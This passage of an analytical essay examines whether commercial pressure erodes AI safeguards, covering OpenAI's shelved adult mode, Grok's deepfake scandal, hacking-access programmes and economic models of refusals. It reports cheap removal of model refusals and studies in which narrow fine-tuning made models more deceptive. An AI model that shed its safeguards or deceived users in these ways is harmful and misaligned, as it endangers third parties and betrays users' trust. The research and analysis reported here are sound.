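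Later revisions in 2025 mostly went the other way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the Model Spec three more times that year:

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September | Limits on what AI agents may do without permission, and a new style of refusal |
| October | Guidance on delusions and mania, and on not encouraging emotional reliance or isolation |
| December | Extra rules for users aged 13 to 17, including a ban on sexualised or violent immersive roleplay |

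With the new style of refusal, "safe completion", the model helps as far as it safely can instead of simply declining. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues much preferred a partial answer to a flat refusal. OpenAI's change is a response to users' frustration with refusals, but it hardly erodes safety, because the model need not help with anything more dangerous.

In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model to produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and said the update directly reflected user feedback. But OpenAI doesn't accept every change that makes a model more permissive. In June 2025 it withdrew an o4-mini update after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of answers.

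### The plan for erotica in ChatGPT

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that he was proud the company hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as saying that such things could "really juice growth or revenue" and that the company does sometimes "get tempted", but that they would conflict with its long-term goal.

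Two months later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as admitting that this made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI now had better tools for handling the serious cases and could safely relax the restrictions for most people. He also said that, as a principle, OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults".

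Altman's explanation strongly supports link A, because the head of the company with the most popular chatbot acknowledged that its safeguards had drawbacks for users. Its support for link D is more ambiguous, because he presented the change as better targeting of a safeguard, not as a sacrifice of safety to please customers.

But OpenAI also had a clear commercial motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman also suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand from users and might be trying both to keep its existing customers and to attract people from specialised services such as Replika. An expert on dating chatbots argued in O'Brien (2025), *Dating chatbot expert*, that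 subscriptions weren't earning OpenAI much and that erotica would bring in "quick money".

Others thought erotica would drive customers away. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age checks and would keep their children off ChatGPT. His prediction runs counter to the market-pressure claim because it implies that a company can lose business by removing a safeguard.

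OpenAI missed its December date for launching adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reports that an executive announced a new target that month, the first quarter of 2026. In January the company began using software to estimate users' ages. It also briefed its wellbeing advisory board on the plan, which the members unanimously opposed. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach", because some users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

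In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as improving the models' intelligence and personality. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

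The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble getting OpenAI's models to produce sexual content reliably after the company had trained them to avoid it. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was difficult to filter out.

Removing some of a model's refusals while preserving others is evidently much harder than removing them all. A hobbyist can remove nearly all of them for a few dollars and doesn't need to preserve any, whereas OpenAI wanted a model that would write erotica for adults and still refuse scenes involving children or a lack of consent. The low cost of removing safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a large company to loosen a rule responsibly.

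OpenAI also couldn't tell reliably who was an adult. The Wall Street Journal reported that its software at times misjudged about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week:

100 million minors × 12% = 12 million

Even if only a small fraction of these 12 million had looked for erotica, that would have been a large number of children. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

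Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors asked why the company should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", an objection that may have been decisive, according to The Next Web. Chatterji and colleagues found that roleplay made up a tiny share of ChatGPT use, which fits the investors' estimate and suggests that most customers would hardly have noticed an adult mode.

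Nolan cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was instead the most common use. Records of what people typed are better evidence of how much they use chatbots for these purposes. Also, someone who discusses a divorce with ChatGPT doesn't necessarily want erotica from it.

OpenAI announced the change because of user demand and perhaps competition, but other people with influence over the company stopped it. Investors care about profit, so their opposition was also a kind of market pressure. The market-pressure claim is mainly about the customers a company could gain by removing a safeguard, but a company that also sells to schools and large businesses has to consider the customers it could lose. Smaller companies such as Muah.AI already serve people who want sexual roleplay, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to stay out of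 that market.

OpenAI hasn't formally cancelled its planned adult mode. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit content. The Model Spec had begun to allow erotica in some contexts a year and a half earlier, although OpenAI says the document usually runs no more than three months ahead of its models' behaviour. A change in a company's published rules is therefore weak evidence of what its users can do.

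Meanwhile, OpenAI became stricter with teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

### Grok and the sale of permissiveness

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the lack of restrictions a selling point for its chatbot, Grok. In 2025 it introduced animated companions, including a highly sexualised character called Ani. Its image generator had a "Spicy" mode, which eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* says produced sexualised deepfakes of celebrities with little moderation. Big Technology, a newsletter, cites a Washington Post report that xAI staff reviewed users' sexual conversations with Grok and worked to train it on them. So xAI did more than leave out refusals. It put labour into making Grok better at sexual conversation.

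Grok could also alter photographs of real people. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, could post a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publish the result as a reply. Most of the people in the photographs were women and girls, some were children, and none had consented. This became an international scandal in early January 2026.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying users. Requiring payment makes abusers easier to identify, but by itself it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay from using the feature. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Politicians in other countries called for bans on X or legal action against X and xAI. A government has more leverage over a chatbot company than a user who cancels a subscription, because it can cut off every customer in the country.

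Grok's audience grew rapidly over the same period. The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), a Reuters report, gives estimates from the research firm Apptopia. Grok's share of the US market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026. Its average gain before the scandal was therefore:

(14% − 1.9%) ÷ 11 months = 1.1 percentage points a month

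In January Grok gained 3.8 points, more than three times as much. The outcry didn't drive away American users at first, and the publicity may have attracted some. But this is a single month, and Grok's growth may already have been accelerating.

The analytics company Similarweb made a much lower estimate of Grok's share, 3.5% of web traffic to AI chatbots in mid-January, according to PPC Land. Apptopia's figures are for the United States and come mainly from apps, which may explain most of the difference. Similarweb's figure may also leave out people who use Grok inside X.

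Nor is it clear how much of the growth came from permissiveness. X gives Grok a large ready-made audience, and xAI released new models and offered free access during the year. Fortune (2026) provides a useful comparison, also based on Apptopia's data:

| Chatbot | Share of app market a year earlier | Share in early 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | 13.6 points |
| Google's Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | 10.5 points |

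Gemini gained nearly as much as Grok, although Google didn't use sexual content to promote it. Gemini had other advantages, including Google's enormous reach. A large company can therefore grow quickly without being permissive, though Grok might have grown more slowly with stricter rules. OpenAI was also losing ground to Gemini, a competitor it couldn't beat by adding erotica.

Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reports that Grok's downloads later fell by nearly 60% from their January level, and that paid adoption was only 0.174%. It links the decline to the deepfake scandal and weak demand from businesses. The limits on image generation may also have removed the feature that attracted some new users. Downloads count only new users, so existing users may have stayed. Still, the low rate of paid adoption suggests that permissiveness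 attracted curious visitors more than lasting customers.

The timing suggests that xAI also influenced OpenAI. Altman praised his company's restraint in August 2025, soon after xAI had introduced Ani, and gave up that restraint in October. This fits the claim that market pressure pushes companies to drop a safeguard once a competitor has. By March 2026, however, Grok had become an example of what could go wrong, and The Star mentions the global condemnation of xAI when explaining why OpenAI's decision came at a sensitive time. Altman cited neither Ani's launch nor the condemnation as his reason, so we can't tell how much either affected OpenAI.

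### Payment processors and Civitai

Companies that a service relies on can also push it to adopt stricter rules. Payment processors pressed Civitai into the 2025 policy change that removed its models of real people.

Civitai's users presumably wanted to keep the models, and some re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. But a payment processor can cut off most of a site's income at once by withdrawing. It loses little by dropping a small website and may avoid a scandal. OpenAI had the same kind of power over AI Dungeon.

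Pressure from payment processors has little to do with how well a safeguard works. A processor may object to sexual content because it damages the processor's reputation, whether or not anyone is harmed, and ignore a model that helps with hacking. Large AI companies are probably less exposed to this pressure than Civitai, because a processor would lose far more revenue by refusing to serve OpenAI.

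### Hacking and weapons

OpenAI didn't extend its new tolerance to weapons. Help with making a bomb is still among the things that its hard rules forbid.

Knowledge of hacking helps both attackers and defenders. A programmer needs to find the flaws in a system to fix them, and a model that refuses to look for flaws is of little use for this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company responded in August 2026 by giving approved defenders two levels of access through its Daybreak programme, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for work that the owner of a system has explicitly authorised. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work.

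Daybreak loosens restrictions only for vetted customers. This approach would suit Schwartz, Hunter and other critics of uncensored models. It disadvantages people who can't easily get approval, such as students and hobbyists, and they have the strongest reason to try an uncensored model instead.

Anthropic chose a different way to limit misuse. In June 2026, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, would have safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Users still get an answer to these requests, so they lose less than they would from a refusal. Leike's performance tax is, in this case, the difference in quality between the two models. It could be negligible for a simple question but severe for a programmer halfway through a difficult task.

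Users can object to rerouting even when they get an answer. In 2025 OpenAI began rerouting parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model. Some ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, an older model, and had already protested when OpenAI replaced it. They told Nolan they worried that the company was switching them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". Their objection was largely emotional. A programmer would care more about getting a less capable model, but either kind of user could move their subscription to a competitor.

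OpenAI's concession to users was temporary. It restored GPT-4o after protests that included a petition with almost 6,000 signatures, but retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Customers will have to wait for better models, while competitors are free to release theirs. A company that cared only about keeping customers would be more likely to release its models with the filters it had.

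It is too soon to know whether Anthropic will lose customers because of the pause. Better filters might stop more attackers while interrupting fewer legitimate users, so the company could have a commercial reason to wait for them. The pause shows that a leading developer will accept a competitive risk to keep a safeguard, at least for a while. That is evidence against a strong version of the market-pressure claim, in which companies soon drop any safeguard that hurts their business.

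Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed the release of its Astra model in August. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. Altman also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The delay concerned the model's abilities and behaviour more than its refusals, so it is better evidence about the race to release models than about whether users dislike restrictions.

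OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time because most of it dated from 2023. Rewriting it could produce better safeguards, since the company can now study risks it previously had to imagine. It could also let a company relax a limit just as the limit begins to matter. Comparing the old and new thresholds would therefore be a better test of link D than counting every revision as progress.

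### Which restrictions companies loosen

The record only partly fits what one might expect of large companies, that they would loosen restrictions on sexual content and contested topics, which many users want, and tighten restrictions on weapons and hacking, which protect other people.

| Type of restriction | What companies did | Who pressed for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other contested topics | OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 | Users, and perhaps politicians |
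| Erotica for adults | xAI offered it; OpenAI announced it and then shelved it | Users for it; advisers, staff and investors against it |
| Sexual images of real people | xAI allowed them and then restricted image generation; Civitai deleted models | Governments and payment processors |
| Teenagers and emotional reliance | OpenAI added rules in 2025 and 2026 | Families, regulators and mental health experts |
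| Weapons and hacking | OpenAI kept its bans but gave approved defenders more access; Anthropic added restrictions | Mainly the companies themselves |

Contested topics were the best candidates for fewer restrictions. OpenAI risked little by letting ChatGPT discuss them, because a balanced answer about immigration, for example, rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. A refusal can annoy users on both sides and may look like political bias, so users and many politicians both wanted fewer refusals on these topics.

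Demand for sexual content was strong enough for xAI to build products around it and for OpenAI to promise to do the same, but both companies met opposition from people other than their users. The type of content matters less than who might be harmed by it. A written love scene for an adult raises few of the problems of an altered photograph of a real woman or an explicit chat with a child. OpenAI couldn't reliably tell adults from children, and it kept the restriction for everyone.

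Large AI companies do not always give way when a safeguard protects only the user. In October 2025, the same month that Altman promised more freedom, OpenAI added rules on emotional reliance, although adults who treat ChatGPT as a companion may well dislike being steered towards other people. Lawsuits can turn harm to a user into a cost for the company, an effect that Askell and colleagues expected liability to have in established industries. OpenAI's goals for the Model Spec include keeping its "license to operate", which depends on courts and regulators as well as on customers.

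Weapons fit the expected pattern, but they are a poor test of market pressure because a company loses almost no business by refusing to help with them. Very few customers want instructions for making a bomb, and in the YouGov poll a large majority opposed such help.

Hacking is a better test of how competition affects restrictions, because many paying customers write software and have good reasons to look for flaws in it. These customers are valuable, notice when a model is less capable, and can switch easily. OpenAI still asked customers to qualify for more access, and Anthropic sent some requests to a weaker model. If only competition mattered, one would expect both companies to offer their models' full abilities to everyone. They could keep these restrictions partly because the best open models were still a few months behind. They will lose more customers by restricting the search for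 software flaws once an uncensored model can do the same work.

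## Whether evidence about refusals tells us about alignment in general

People remove refusals from open models, and some leave products that tighten their content rules. But the argument that market pressure erodes alignment was originally about powerful AI systems that might not do what people want, which is a rather different matter from a chatbot's content rules. Inferring from the evidence about refusals that markets erode alignment assumes that refusals are a fair sample of alignment, so that pressure on them shows what will happen to a developer's other safety work.

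### Restricting a model and aligning it with its user

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition doesn't depend on how much the AI knows, so an assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe that H prefers apples to oranges is still aligned.

By this definition, removing refusals can make a model more aligned with the person who runs it. If a novelist asks for a gory scene, the original model declines and the altered one writes it. The user has removed a restriction but usually kept the assistant training that makes the model try to help.

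Customers have also favored models with that training. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), point out that GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but that nobody could have released something like ChatGPT to the public before 2021, because language models repeated offensive stereotypes to people who hadn't asked for them. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days of releasing it because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Training on human feedback largely solved this problem and made chatbots a multi-billion-dollar industry.

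Uncensored models don't keep their assistant training perfectly, however. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and uncensored versions of two models on 21,600 decisions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The originals never refused this task, so a clean removal of refusals should have changed nothing. The uncensored versions still followed instructions, but they forecast a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. None of the versions could predict the market, so the extra optimism didn't reflect better judgement. Someone who uses an uncensored model as an adviser may get different advice from what the original would give, without knowing it.

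Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a more direct reason not to treat refusals as a measure of alignment in general. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to have this effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. In one model, Gemma-4-31B, refusals rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Deception rose by 0.425 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For a model that was deceptive in 60% of tests beforehand, such a shift would mean:

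60% + (0.425 × 40%) = 77%

Anyone who looked only at refusals would have thought Gemma slightly safer than before. The exact figures are uncertain because AI judges graded the answers and the researchers ran each fine-tune only once, but refusals and honesty can clearly change separately.

### The reply that alignment should protect other people

Whether a model counts as aligned under Christiano's definition depends on who the operator is. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano refers to what an AI's designer wants. Meta wanted Llama 2 to refuse, so by that standard, removing the refusals made the model less aligned with its designer.

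Many people also want alignment to include the safety of third parties, which someone gives up by removing refusals. Christiano accepts that broader definitions are defensible. Askell and colleagues list limited potential for misuse as a requirement of responsible AI development. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", and it is hardly reasonable for a model to help with every request.

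The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment probably makes AI more dangerous overall, because malicious people can control an aligned system more easily. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, doubts this conclusion. But uncensored models illustrate the problem Yum describes, since fraudsters also want an assistant that tries to do what it is told.

Some refusals matter whatever the user intends. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety against misuse mostly depends on things outside the model, but makes an exception for sexual images of children, which are always wrong to produce.

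Christiano would keep alignment research separate from questions about which AI people may use. In a 2022 post, he says customers should be free to use whatever AI they want, while regulators and legislators decide how to restrict it. His own priority is to stop developers from deploying systems that might kill everyone, and he worries that frustration with very inoffensive chatbots could turn people against that work too. One commenter feared that annoyed users would stop trying to align models "even with themselves", but most makers of uncensored models haven't stopped trying.

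Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, shares the worry about a backlash but disputes the separation. One reason to agree is that developers may use similar training methods to keep much more powerful systems within limits. If ten examples can undo much of a model's safety training, that is a warning about how fragile those methods are, whatever one thinks of the content rules. It doesn't show that customers want to remove every kind of safeguard.

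The inference from refusals to alignment in general therefore partly holds under the broader definition. Removing refusals does remove something that alignment should arguably include, but that part protects other people, and buyers and sellers have a particular reason to neglect it.

### Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as people in the cars. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and those brakes protect pedestrians even if the drivers don't care about them. A model's refusal to help a stalker protects only the victim, so the stalker, who is the customer, has no similar reason to want it.

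According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may invest too little in preventing such harms because the cost of developing a product doesn't include the damage it does to society. Victims of fake sexual images, for example, suffer psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the price of the software.

Suppose people can buy the same chatbot with or without each of three safeguards, at the same price. The table gives invented numbers for the average monthly value of each safeguard per customer.

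| Safeguard (invented figures) | Benefit to buyer | Cost to buyer | Benefit to others | Buyer's net gain | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that reduce false answers | $10 | $4 | $1 | +$6 | +$7 |
| Well-targeted refusals | $0 | $2 | $5 | −$2 | +$3 |
| Badly targeted refusals | $0 | $6 | $5 | −$6 | −$1 |

A purely self-interested buyer chooses the checks and avoids both kinds of refusal. Avoiding the badly targeted refusals is also best for society, because they cost more than they are worth. But society loses $3 when the buyer avoids the well-targeted ones.

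The buyer would choose the well-targeted refusals if the unrestricted chatbot cost over $2 more. Courts could bring this about by making its seller pay for the harm it causes, provided that the seller passed the cost on to customers. The share of the harm that the seller would have to pay is more than:

$2 ÷ $5 = 40%

If the developer targeted the refusals better and halved their cost to the buyer, 20% would be enough. Liability and better targeting therefore reinforce each other. Neither would do much about a free download, which may have no seller to sue or price to raise.

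*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which businesses do bear the cost of accidents. For instance, competing travel agencies might rent a language model from one developer to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take sales from rivals. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, but the developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

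Competition among the agencies thus has the opposite effect from the one in the market-pressure claim. But Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, so the analysis excludes refusals that annoy users. It also excludes catastrophic risks. It applies best to safeguards like the checks in the example, whose benefits go to the businesses that pay for them.

### Which safety measures are most exposed

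If the market-pressure claim is right, a safeguard should be most at risk when customers notice its drawbacks, other people get most of the benefit, and a competitor offers a similar product without it. Refusals of dangerous requests meet all three conditions, but only for the few customers who make such requests.

Monitoring for misuse also mainly benefits other people. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), 1,999 American users of AI assistants chose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations ($15.24 when the task was highly sensitive), but only $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

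These are large sums, but people rarely act on such preferences. In the same survey, about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a more private plan. A company may therefore lose few customers by monitoring them until something draws attention to it, as happened when AI Dungeon's staff read players' stories. Zou didn't ask about automated screening for misuse, which probably bothers people less because no person reads what they wrote.

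A slower release affects every customer who wants the better model, including those whose requests are never refused. Customers don't see the extra testing, but they notice when a rival's model is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies risk losing market share when they delay a model for more tests. But Askell and colleagues note that coming second can help a company, which can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. The pressure against a slower release therefore depends on how much a company gains by being first.

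Protection against deception should be easier to sell because people don't want an assistant that lies, but customers reward honesty only when they can recognise it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people preferred false answers to refusals. Christiano expects honesty to become harder to ensure once AI systems make claims that people can't check. Researchers can miss such problems too. Domingues and colleagues tested models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. The misalignment score was 0.00 on a standard set of eight questions, but a more detailed test found more discrimination.

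Experience only partly helps customers judge an assistant. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. This difference may be partly because people choose assistants they already trust. An AI that deceived its users skilfully could also earn their trust. Developers may therefore neglect protection against deception, even though no customer objects to such protection.

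| Measure | Who mainly benefits | Do customers notice the cost? | Expected market pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, accurate answers | The customer | Yes, but they also notice the benefit | In favour |
| Protection against hidden deception | The customer and others | Rarely, and they seldom notice the benefit | Neglect |
| Automated monitoring | Others | Rarely | Weak |
| Human review of conversations | Others | Yes, once they know about it | Potentially strong |
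| Refusals of dangerous requests | Others | Only those who make such requests | Strong for a few customers |
| Slower release | Mostly others | Yes, if a rival has a better model | Strong if being first matters |

This ranking is a prediction from the economic argument. The evidence about refusals tests only one row of it directly.

### Commercial pressure and misuse

In the invented example, refusals were worth an average of $5 a month per customer to other people. Suppose the chatbot has a million customers, and the whole $5 comes from stopping one of them from causing $5 million of harm a month:

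$5,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 customers = $5 per customer

Suppose a company's refusals would stop one person from causing serious harm, and only that person switches to an uncensored model. The company loses one subscription and has no reason to relax its rules, but everyone else loses the entire benefit of the refusals. Low demand for uncensored models is therefore evidence against strong commercial pressure to relax the rules, but not against serious misuse.

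The case for expecting little commercial pressure is based on how most people use AI. Narayanan and colleagues argue that ordinary people use products and don't have the time or expertise to install and modify an open model. Lack of time and expertise matters less than it did in 2023, since one command can now install an uncensored model, but most people still have little reason to look for one.

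There is still reason to worry about misuse, because a few people have both the motive and the skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users won't remove safeguards, but adds that "highly motivated malicious actors are a concern". Such people might also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that refusals were never a realistic defence against governments or scammers. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one. They would rather protect what attackers target, such as social media and software. They also argued in 2023 that the open models already available were good enough for scams and disinformation. If so, another uncensored model adds little to those risks.

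The International AI Safety Report calls this added danger the marginal risk of a release. It warns that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable compared with the models already available. The reply by Narayanan and colleagues is convincing for scams, which don't require the best model. It is less convincing for biological weapons or sophisticated hacking, because a more capable open model might help someone do what they couldn't do with an older one.

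Some misuse depends on how many people have access to an uncensored model. For harassment or fake sexual images, a hundred times as many users could mean roughly a hundred times as many victims. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate may give up if a chatbot refuses, and Narayanan and colleagues think refusals work well against such casual attempts.

Commercial pressure and expert misuse also need different remedies. Better-targeted refusals may keep customers, but they won't stop an expert who has the weights, whereas filtering the training data might.
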